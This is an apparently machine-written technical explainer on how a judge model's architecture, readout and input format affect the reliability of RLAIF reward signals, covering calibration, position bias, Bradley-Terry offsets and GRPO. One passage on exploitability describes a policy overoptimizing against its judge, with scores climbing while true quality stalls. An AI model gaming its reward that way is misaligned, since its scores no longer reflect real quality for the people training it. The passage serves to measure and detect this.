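# How a judge model's architecture affects the reliability of its reward signal

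## What a judge model is and how the main designs differ

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using quality judgments from a second model instead of a person. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the model that scores or compares its outputs the judge. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human annotators compare pairs of answers. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) credits RLAIF with a large saving on annotation. The paper also notes that judges tend to favour their own output and to favour an answer because of its position in the input.

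Some tasks need no judge because a program can compare an arithmetic answer with a known solution or run unit tests on code. Proofs, open-ended answers and most chatbot requests have no such check, so on these tasks the policy can learn only what the judge's scores reflect.

### One pass of RLAIF

The policy receives a prompt and writes several responses. The judge gives each response a numerical score. Training then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and the rest less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) also includes in this loop a frozen copy of the policy from before training, which is used to measure and penalize how far the policy has drifted. The loop repeats over many batches of prompts.

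The update depends on how a response scores relative to the others in its group. Suppose the judge gives four responses 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so the update uses the differences +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here 0.21, as described in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). With that division, compressing the same four scores into a tenth of the range would leave the update unchanged. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) omits the division so that the size of the judge's probabilities affects the policy.

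Developers can also use a judge before policy training begins. They run it over pairs of responses, record its preferences, and then either train a separate reward model on them or tune the policy on them directly. Lambert notes that many teams adopted prompted chat models for this purpose. A labelling judge goes through a fixed set of responses once, and its mistakes end up in a dataset that people can inspect. A live judge scores new responses as the policy learns, and each update reinforces any mistakes in the policy's favour. A model may therefore be reliable enough for labelling but not for live scoring.

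### Attention, readout and input format

The labels that papers tend to use for judges, "encoder", "classifier" and "generative model", describe different properties, so more than one can apply to the same judge. "Encoder" refers to how information flows inside the network, and "classifier head" refers to how the network produces a number. "Generative" also refers to how the network produces its output, and usually implies that the judge is built on a chat model. Both encoders and chat models can have a classifier head. It is therefore clearer to describe a judge by three separate choices.

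One difference between judge models is the direction of attention. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called its hidden state. The layers use attention to mix information between tokens. Decoder-only models, the design used for today's chat models, limit this mixing with a causal mask. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later token, which makes its weight zero, so each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. A bidirectional encoder such as BERT has no causal mask, so the hidden state of an answer's first word also depends on its last word.

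This choice is less tied to the rest of the design than the usual labels suggest. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.8-27B, a decoder with 64 layers. They removed the causal mask from the 16 full-attention layers, left the other 48 layers, which are recurrent and run from left to right, unchanged, and trained the model further. The resulting model is neither a BERT-style encoder nor an ordinary decoder.

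The readout is how a judge model produces a score from its backbone, the pretrained network it is built on. A linear head multiplies one hidden state by learned weights to produce a number. A masked slot makes use of an encoder's pretraining in filling in blanks. The input ends in a sentence with a gap, and the probabilities of the possible fillers give the verdict. A decoder can use the probabilities of its next token in a similar way. *GRAM* (2025) trains a model to continue a prompt and two responses with "A" or "B", and takes the probability of the letter as the preference. A decoder can also write an analysis before its verdict, as in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), but this requires one pass through the network for every token of the analysis.

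Judge models differ in input format. A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, a pairwise judge compares two, and a listwise judge, which is rarer in this literature, ranks a whole set. The formats are not interchangeable. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that a response with a pointwise score of 5 does not always beat a response with a 4 when the same judge compares them side by side, and that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

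Most scalar reward models today, which give a single number per response, are decoder-only models with a new head. Lambert describes the default as a causal language model whose hidden state at the last token passes through a linear layer, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same design. So a paper that compares "discriminative" and "generative" judges is usually comparing two ways of getting a judgment from the same kind of causal model, and its result doesn't apply to encoders. Encoder judges also exist, though most are small. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) uses a 0.3-billion-parameter version of the encoder DeBERTa as a general-purpose reward model. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built the TinyRM judges on ModernBERT, a newer encoder, and found that having the model fill in a masked token worked much better than a classification head.

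Single-pass decision models, which appeared in 2026, span the older categories. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, defines such a model as a map from a state, a question and a list of options to a probability for each option. The model scores every option in one pass without writing text, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This defines only the interface, so the architecture can vary. Laya, one of the models that Brom audited, is a bidirectional encoder with a mask token in front of each option and a small network that scores those positions. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge has a causal backbone and a trained head. According to *StartLux-Decision* (2026), open models of this kind take their probabilities either from dedicated heads or from the language model's own scores for the option tokens. *Decision Model Factory* (2026) uses the option-token scores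 and corrects the probabilities with a temperature that softens or sharpens them, fitted separately for each type of answer.

| Judge | Attention | Readout | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scalar reward model | causal | linear head at the last token | one response |
| DeBERTa reward model | bidirectional | linear head | one response |
| TinyRM (Pan) | bidirectional | masked slot | two responses |
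| *GRAM* | causal | probability of a verdict token | two responses |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | causal | written reasoning, then a verdict | two responses |
| Judge of Agnihotri and Kapoor | causal | trained head over options | one response and a typed question |
| GLiDE (Allahyar and colleagues) | bidirectional in 16 of 64 layers | linear head over option codes | any state and a typed question |
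| Laya (Brom) | bidirectional | score at a mask token before each option | any state and a typed question |

### One prompt and two answers through each design

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat differ by one word. Answer A correctly describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. Answer B replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong.

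A scalar reward model processes the prompt with answer A, takes the hidden state at the last token and maps it to a number. It then does the same with answer B, with no trace of A in the input. The reward model that Liu and colleagues used, with 8 billion parameters, gave 4.48 to A and 4.47 to B. To read such scores as a preference, one needs the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each item a positive strength and sets the chance that it wins equal to its share of the two strengths. With each strength written as e to the power of a score r, this becomes

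P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For the two answers, the formula gives sigmoid(0.01), or 0.502, which is almost an even chance. Liu and colleagues also tried a longer answer with the same error. It scored 4.66, so the correct answer has a 0.455 chance of being preferred over it.

Training works backwards from the same formula. For every pair in the data, with a chosen and a rejected response, the loss is

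loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.688 for a gap of 0.01 in the right direction, 0.787 for a gap of 0.18 in the wrong direction, and 0.049 for a gap of 3 in the right direction, so training widens the gap in the right direction. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4.48 on this prompt can't be compared with a 4.48 on another. An encoder with a linear head does the same two computations without the mask and returns the same kind of number.

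TinyRM takes both answers in a single input, labelled 0 and 1, followed by the sentence "The better option is choice" and a blank. One pass through the model scores every word that could fill the blank, but only the scores for "0" and "1" are used. For example, with made-up scores of 1.2 for "0" and 0.4 for "1", the probability that answer 0 is better would be sigmoid(1.2 − 0.4), or 0.69.

A generative judge without reasoning also takes both answers as input, and it outputs a distribution over the next token, for example 0.66 for "A", 0.30 for "B" and 0.04 for everything else. That is enough to compare two answers, but a reward used during training has to apply to a single response. Wang and colleagues describe the usual solution. The policy produces one reference response by always taking its most probable next token, the judge compares each sampled response with that reference, and the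 probability of a win becomes the reward. The reward therefore depends on the reference as well as the response.

A judge that reasons in writing first produces a few paragraphs, for example about superposition and entanglement, and then gives its verdict as a letter. The letter alone gives a score of 1 or 0. The probability the judge assigns to that letter adds little, since Wang and colleagues report that it often collapses to nearly 0 or 1 once the reasoning is written. Getting a graded score requires sampling the judge repeatedly. If six of eight verdicts favor A, for example, A's score is 0.75.

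Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model would receive answer A by itself, along with the question of whether its final answer is correct and the options "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose it returns 0.80 for "correct", and 0.70 when the order of the options is reversed. A curve with two parameters then adjusts the average, 0.75, to match the observed frequency of correct answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted this curve on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and froze it before training began. If the curve turned 0.75 into 0.71, the reward for A would be 0.71. The model would score answer B separately in the same way, so the two rewards need not sum to one.

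### Four properties and their measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of all verdicts with a stated probability of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Brom stresses that this is a property of groups of verdicts and implies nothing about any single one. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in the bin:

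ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

Suppose a judge gives five verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, all correct, and five with a confidence of 0.6, two of them correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each group has half the weight, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The five verdicts at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the two correct verdicts at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 1.45, so the Brier score is 0.145.

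A second judge might return the same ten verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 every time. Seven of the ten are right, so its ECE is zero, though its confidence is useless for telling good verdicts from bad. Its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the first judge's. Agnihotri and Kapoor make this point and choose between methods using two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the log-loss, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the true outcome. Both have their best expected value when the stated probability is the true one. ECE also depends on the bins. With one bin for all ten judgments, the first judge has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70, and its ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.05 because underconfidence in one half cancels overconfidence in the other. Agnihotri and Kapoor use 10 bins and Brom uses 15, so their ECE values are only roughly comparable. Brom also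 sums the Brier score over all options, which doubles it when there are two.

A related measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. It measures ranking and doesn't depend on calibration. The AUROC is 0.86 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second.

Accuracy on unfamiliar data, or out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is the share of correct choices on material that differs in kind from the judge's training data. Five benchmarks supply most of the figures:

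- *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts with one preferred and one rejected answer, over chat, reasoning and safety.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly with one good answer among four, which puts random guessing at 25%.
- RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and renders each in three styles, so that a wrong answer can be the better-looking one.
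- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, combines 16,038 human preferences with sets of 32 responses per prompt whose correctness a program can check.

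Any of these may be out-of-distribution for a judge, depending on its training data, which developers do not always publish. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased human conversations. They did this to keep the benchmark independent of the tests that developers later run on the trained policy, but it also makes a judge less likely to have trained on the prompts. Leading judges score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but an unknown part of the drop comes from having to choose among four answers instead of two.

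You can test a judge's sensitivity to order by swapping the two answers and measuring how often its verdict stays the same. Tan and colleagues include this test in their accuracy figure by counting a pair as wrong if the judge contradicts itself. Under this rule, a pairwise judge that chose at random each time would score 25%. A scalar reward model with random scores would get 50%, because it scores each answer alone and so order can't change its verdict. Averaging over both orders, as Agnihotri and Kapoor do with their options, removes the order bias from the reward. But if a pairwise judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, every answer averages 0.5 and the reward can't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

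A judge's exploitability shows only over time, so researchers track its average score on the policy's current responses alongside a measure of true quality that isn't used in the reward. If the score keeps climbing while quality stalls or falls, the policy is overoptimizing against the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran an answer-key check throughout training with zero weight in the reward. Their judge's scores are probabilities of a correct answer, so they can be compared directly with the check's results. A Bradley-Terry model's scores have no such unit, so one can compare only the direction of the two curves. PPE offers a substitute that needs no training run, though it doesn't measure what a policy learns to do over thousands of updates. It picks the highest-scoring of K responses, lets K grow from 1 to 32, and records how often the pick is correct. If accuracy starts to fall as K grows,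 the judge's top scores tend to go to bad answers.

### What else changes when the architecture changes

Two judges that differ in architecture nearly always differ in something else too, most obviously size. Encoders in this literature mostly have well under a billion parameters, and Pan compares a 400-million-parameter TinyRM with a decoder 175 times as large. Differences in pretraining are harder to see. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from different chat models differ in ability, even within one model family.

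Fine-tuning data and input format can matter as much as anything in the network. In Pan's results on RewardBench, the DeBERTa reward model scores 64.9% overall and 38.5% on reasoning, while the large TinyRM judges score 86.4% and 91.2%. Both are bidirectional encoders, and Pan lists both at 400 million parameters. They differ in pretraining, preference data and readout, and TinyRM uses a separate specialist for each domain. TinyRM also receives both answers together, which the official RewardBench procedure does not allow, and Pan concedes that the comparison is not like for like. Since two encoders of the same size can differ by more than 20 points, a gap of a few points between an encoder and a decoder is weak evidence about the effect of attention.

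Better-controlled comparisons rule out some explanations for why judges differ, but not all. Agnihotri and Kapoor compare their judge with the same 27-billion-parameter backbone read through its ordinary next-token probabilities, using the same prompt and calibration procedure. That rules out size and pretraining, but the decision head had extra training on decision tasks, so both readout and training still differ. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar judge and a generative judge on one preference dataset, using the same 3-billion-parameter backbone. Size and pretraining are equal, but input format and readout both differ. The scalar judge scores one response at a time through a linear head, while the generative judge compares two responses and writes its verdict. The dataset also includes human annotators' rationales, from which the generative judge can learn to reason before its verdict,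 but the scalar judge's loss doesn't use them.

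## What can be derived from the architecture alone

Some properties of a judge follow from the formula that turns its input into a score, so one can establish them without running a benchmark. The simplest is that a scalar reward model's preference doesn't depend on the order of the answers. The model scores each answer separately, so its preference depends only on the difference between the scores, r(A) − r(B). Listing B first only flips the sign of this difference, so the same answer wins by the same margin. This holds for encoders and decoders, trained or untrained.

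The guarantee covers only the order of the two answers, though. An error in the opening line of an answer may well affect the score differently from the same error halfway down. A single-pass decision model that judges one answer at a time still receives a list of options such as "correct" and "incorrect", whose order can matter (hence the averaging by Agnihotri and Kapoor). With pointwise scoring, the judge also never compares the answers directly. *Seeing the Options* (2026), a paper on decision models for images, cites evidence that this lack of interaction between candidates disturbs LLM judges' selections.

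### Two answers in one input

For a pairwise judge, let z(A, B) be the log-odds that the answer in the first slot is better when A is in that slot. A judge without position bias would satisfy z(B, A) = −z(A, B). Nothing in an ordinary transformer enforces this, whatever its attention. Any two values split into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on position:

content = (z(A, B) − z(B, A)) / 2

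position = (z(A, B) + z(B, A)) / 2

Suppose z(A, B) is 1.2 and z(B, A) is −0.2. The content part is then 0.7 in favour of A, and the position part is 0.5 in favour of the first slot. A wins in both orders, with a probability of 0.77 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. If the content part were only 0.3, the log-odds for the first slot would be 0.8 and 0.2, and whichever answer came first would win. The verdict flips when the position part is larger in magnitude than the content part, so a judge with a moderate slot preference gives inconsistent verdicts on close pairs and consistent ones on easy pairs. A reversal rate therefore depends on the test pairs as well as the judge, though *BayesJudge* (2026) found that judges also differ widely on the same data.

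*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to the causal mask and to position encodings, which mark where each token is. Both act through attention, the only part of the network that depends on position. Feed-forward layers, projections and normalization process each token separately and give the same result wherever the token stands.

If a judge with a causal mask reads answer A before answer B, the hidden states of B's tokens can draw on A, but those of A's tokens can't draw on B. Only the tokens after both answers can combine them on equal terms. Bidirectional attention removes this asymmetry, but the position encodings remain. Two 100-token answers after a 20-token prompt occupy positions 21 to 120 and 121 to 220, and training can teach the judge to favor either range. A bidirectional network without position encodings couldn't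 detect token order, so it couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Labels such as "A" and "B" are another cue, but *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that order still changed answers after the labels were removed.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025) show in *Set-LLM* that removing the causal mask alone can do little to reduce a model's sensitivity to option order. They fine-tuned the decoder Gemma 2B on multiple-choice questions, once with its causal mask and once with bidirectional attention over the prompt, keeping ordinary position encodings in both. They measured average accuracy across the possible option orders, and a stricter accuracy that counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order. On PIQA, which is the closest to pairwise judging because each question has two options, accuracy fell from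 84.1% on the average measure to 76.8% on the stricter one with the causal mask, and from 82.8% to 76.5% with bidirectional attention. On ARC-Challenge, the drops were from 55.2% to 23.7% and from 57.6% to 27.5%. These were converted decoders, so an encoder pretrained without a causal mask might behave differently, but its architecture would not guarantee order invariance either.

### Which way the bias points

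Predicting the direction of the bias is harder, because attention acts through dozens of layers. In a toy model with three tokens, a causal mask, no position encodings, and attention spread evenly over every permitted token, the third token draws a third of its content from each token after one layer. After two layers, 61% comes from token 1, 28% from token 2 and 11% from token 3, because token 2 now passes on some of token 1's content. After three layers, token 1's share is 79%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a causal network made only of attention layers, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as depth grows, regardless of the text.

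Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output. If half of each layer's output comes through this shortcut, the shares in the toy case after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, a U shape in which both ends outweigh the middle. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) showed that with residual connections, the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable and depends on the total amount of attention mixing across layers. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance from measured token influence was 0.09 for this version of the theory and 0.62 for the attention-only version. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found the same U shape in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random weights. In Qwen2, it was nearly identical with and without rotary position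 encodings, the most common kind. The tendency therefore exists before training, though Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome it.

Position encodings bias attention toward nearby tokens. One kind subtracts m from the attention score for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues derive that, in an attention-only network with t layers, influence peaks about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, the peak is about 228 tokens back for 24 layers and twice as far for 48. The peak therefore moves toward earlier text as layers are added and toward recent text as m increases.

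For a judge that gives its verdict at the end of the input, the mask increases the first answer's influence, while residual connections and position encodings increase the second's. The theory does not determine which effect is stronger in a given judge. The answer with more weight in the final hidden state may still lose, because its flaws also weigh more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the direction of the bias varies even within one model family, Qwen1.5-Chat. On RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.5% when the correct answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model did better when the correct answer came first, scoring 87.2% compared with 75.7% when it came second.

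Training data can override the architecture's tendency. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight encoders and decoders on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Before this training, the encoders mildly favored early text and the decoders late text. Afterward, all eight favored the position where the relevant passage had appeared in training. Training with evenly spread passages cut position sensitivity by 56–87%. These models turn single documents into vectors for search and don't compare two answers, so the figures may not carry over to judges. But the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained also learned whatever position bias the data contained, with or without a causal mask, as long as they had position encodings. A pairwise judge trained mostly on pairs with the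 better answer first could likewise learn to favor the first answer.

### Ways to guarantee symmetry

The simplest remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average the results. In the example above, A got 0.77 in the first slot and 0.55 in the second, which average to 0.66. B got 0.45 and 0.23, which average to 0.34. The two averages sum to one, and swapping the answers doesn't change them because it only reorders the terms. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the exact content part, 0.7, which converts to a probability of 0.67.

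Averaging over both orders of two answers doubles the compute. For k answers in one input, full symmetry takes k! runs, which is 24 for four answers and 120 for five. Egressy and Stühmer note that rotating the list needs only k runs but doesn't guarantee the same result for every order. For long lists, splitting the work into pairs takes fewer runs than full symmetry. Comparing eight sampled answers with one reference, in both orders, takes 16 runs, and comparing all eight with each other takes 56. A pointwise judge needs eight. In a review of earlier work, *Hearing the Order* (2025) describes averaging over orders as consistently effective against position bias, though it requires this extra compute.

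Wang, Zhang and colleagues built the symmetry into the attention instead, without retraining. In their method, PINE, the tokens of each answer can attend to the other answer, while attention inside an answer stays causal. PINE also replaces the original positions. When the network processes a token of A, it treats A as the last answer and B as the one before it, and it does the reverse for a token of B. For each token after both answers, PINE computes attention without position encodings, averages it over each answer's length, and places the answer that receives more attention closer to the token. Neither these steps nor the word embeddings that enter the first layer depend on the original order, so the output of every layer, and therefore the verdict, is the same for both orders.

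On the reasoning part of RewardBench, PINE gave the following accuracies, in percent. The midpoint column is the mean of the two fixed-order scores.

| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Midpoint | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
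| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

PINE's invariance to order is proved, but its gain in accuracy is modest and uneven. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. That baseline looks too low, because a random mix of two orders should score about halfway between them, yet in four of the seven rows the shuffled score is below both. Measured against the midpoint, PINE gains between about zero and 6 points, except with Qwen1.5 72B, where it loses 7. On the whole of RewardBench, PINE stays within 1.5 points of the midpoint for every other judge in the table.

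An unoptimized implementation of PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference to judge pairs, so it saved no time over running both orders. With Llama-3 8B, PINE scored 73.4% on reasoning, against 69.0% for averaging the two orders, but the difference on the full benchmark was less than one percentage point.

Set-LLM, the design of Egressy and Stühmer, needs retraining but only one run per question. Position numbers restart at the same value for every option, and a mask stops options from attending to each other, so only the rest of the text connects them. Without the mask, restarting the numbers would mix the options up, and the network couldn't tell, for example, which of two people called Paris great and which called it awful. Across five base models and four datasets, Set-LLM matched or beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in nearly every case and lost no accuracy under the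 worst order. The tests used multiple-choice questions, not long responses. Numbering the options would break the guarantee that their order has no effect. Rounding errors can also break it, so Egressy and Stühmer ran their evaluations at full 32-bit precision.

### What a Bradley-Terry score leaves open

Pointwise scoring avoids these problems, but a reward model trained on preference pairs has a different one: nothing in its training fixes where zero is. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt x, and replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

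(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change it. In the example below, prompt 1 has a correct and a wrong answer, and prompt 2 has two wrong answers, one worse than the other. The second reward model gives the same rewards as the first, minus 3 on prompt 1 and plus 3 on prompt 2.

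| Answer | Model 1: r | sigmoid(r) | Model 2: r | sigmoid(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, correct | 1.5 | 0.82 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Prompt 1, wrong | −0.5 | 0.38 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Prompt 2, wrong | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Prompt 2, worse | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Both models have a gap of 2 on each prompt, which gives a preference probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127 per pair, so they fit the preference data equally well. But if we read sigmoid(r) as the probability that an answer is correct, model 2 would give 0.18 to the only correct answer and 0.97 to a wrong one. Sigmoid(r) is the probability of beating an imaginary answer with a score of zero, and training never determines how good that answer is. The sigmoid of the difference between two scores is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, which on prompt 2 is 0.88 for a wrong answer.

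*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It proves that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, and that they lead to the same optimal policy when training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The training objective causes this, not the linear head. Suppose the same network with the same head trains on labels of "correct" and "incorrect", with the loss −log sigmoid(r) for a correct answer and −log(1 − sigmoid(r)) for an incorrect one. On prompt 1, model 1's scores give a total loss of 0.68. Adding 3 to both scores raises it to 2.59, so this objective penalizes a wrong offset. The resulting probabilities have a defined meaning, though whether they are accurate on new data is an empirical question. A pairwise verdict also has a defined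 meaning, but it is relative, so a win probability of 0.5 against a reference answer could mean that both answers are excellent or both are useless.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves that pairwise losses produce no gradient toward a uniform shift in the scores for a prompt. This leaves each prompt's offset unconstrained, but the offset need not be random, because one network scores all prompts with shared weights. If training on some prompts raises the score for a sign of careful work, the network will tend to score careful answers higher on other prompts too. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that scores are comparable between items connected by similar training comparisons, but that comparisons between unconnected domains have no basis.

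Developers can fix the offset by adding a term to the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) penalizes the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average toward zero. This was needed to combine several reward models, because the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own offset. But the same penalty would make scores harder to compare across prompts, since it pulls a pair of good answers and a pair of bad ones toward the same average.

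### Which errors reach the policy

Whether a bad offset does any harm depends on what the training does with the score. GRPO computes the advantage of answer i, the number that says how strongly to reinforce it, as

advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation,

with both statistics taken over the answers to the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that this is unchanged if every score is shifted or multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose four answers have true probabilities of being correct of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and a perfectly calibrated judge returns exactly these. Their mean is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.27. The other rows show what happens when the judge's scores are wrong in different ways.

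| Change to the scores | Scores | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | +0.35, +0.15, −0.15, −0.35 | +1.30, +0.56, −0.56, −1.30 |
| Add 5 | 5.90, 5.70, 5.40, 5.20 | +0.35, +0.15, −0.15, −0.35 | +1.30, +0.56, −0.56, −1.30 |
| Divide by 10 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.04, 0.02 | +0.035, +0.015, −0.015, −0.035 | +1.30, +0.56, −0.56, −1.30 |
| Triple the log-odds | 1.00, 0.93, 0.23, 0.02 | +0.46, +0.38, −0.31, −0.53 | +1.07, +0.90, −0.73, −1.23 |
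| Add 3 to the log-odds | 0.99, 0.98, 0.93, 0.83 | +0.06, +0.04, −0.00, −0.10 | +0.96, +0.71, −0.06, −1.60 |
| Raise to the fifth power | 0.59, 0.17, 0.01, 0.00 | +0.40, −0.02, −0.18, −0.19 | +1.66, −0.10, −0.76, −0.80 |

Subtracting the mean removes the offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A judge whose only errors are in offset and scale, however large, therefore trains the policy exactly as a perfect judge would. The distortions in the last three rows keep the order of the answers but change the update. An overconfident judge, with tripled log-odds, reinforces the second answer almost as strongly as the first. Raising the scores to the fifth power makes the second answer's advantage negative, so training makes that answer less likely even though it has a 70% chance of being correct.

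That last result is consistent with *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents. It writes a policy update as a sum over pairs of responses and shows that an order-preserving distortion can rescale a pair's contribution but can't reverse it. An answer's distance from the mean is the average of its differences from all the answers, and here the second answer's deficit to the first has grown until it exceeds its combined lead over the two lower-scoring answers.

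The row with 3 added to the log-odds shows why passing sigmoid(r) to GRPO instead of r turns a harmless offset into a distortion. The offset cancels in raw scores, but not after a sigmoid. Position bias can have the same effect. If a pairwise judge always gets the sampled answer in the first slot and a reference in the second, a constant slot preference adds the same amount to every answer's log-odds. After the sigmoid, this changes the sizes of the advantages but not the ranking. A slot preference that varies from answer to answer can also change the ranking.

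Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in scores, which may be pure noise, into a full-sized update. For example, scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. *Plan-R1* (2025) describes this as implicitly weighting each group by one over its standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so the judge's confidence has no effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor leave out the division, which avoids this problem but makes the scale of the judge's scores matter again.

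The invariance to scale also fails when training adds several rewards together, a problem that *MO-GRPO* (2025) tries to fix. Suppose one answer gets 0.9 from the judge and 0 for format, while another gets 0.2 from the judge and 1 for format. The second has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. Doubling the judge's scores would put the first ahead, 1.8 to 1.4.

Older training methods give less protection against offsets. PPO (proximal policy optimization) relies on a second network to predict the expected reward, and *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding an offset to all scores for a prompt changes PPO's update. Rafailov and colleagues' result shows that the offset leaves the best attainable policy unchanged, but rescaling the scores does change it. In their formula, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β), where r is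 the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4. Doubling the scores raises that factor to 55.

### Filtering across prompts

Developers also use judges to select training data, which often means comparing answers to different prompts. Suppose they keep the two highest-scoring answers of the four in the table of Bradley-Terry scores. With model 1's scores, they keep the better answer to each prompt. With model 2's scores, which fit the preference data equally well, they keep both wrong answers to prompt 2 and discard the only correct answer of the four.

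A fixed threshold is even more sensitive to changes in the scores. With a cut-off of 0.8, one of the four answers in the GRPO table passes on its undistorted score. All four pass after adding 5 to each score, none pass after dividing by 10, and two pass after tripling the log-odds. The next table shows which errors can change the outcome for each use of a score, assuming that the rescaling and the distortion are the same for all prompts.

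| Use of the score | Offset that varies by prompt | Rescaling | Order-preserving distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer to one prompt | no | no | no |
| GRPO | no | no | yes |
| GRPO without the division | no | yes | yes |
| Top share of answers across prompts | yes | no | no |
| Fixed threshold | yes | yes | yes |

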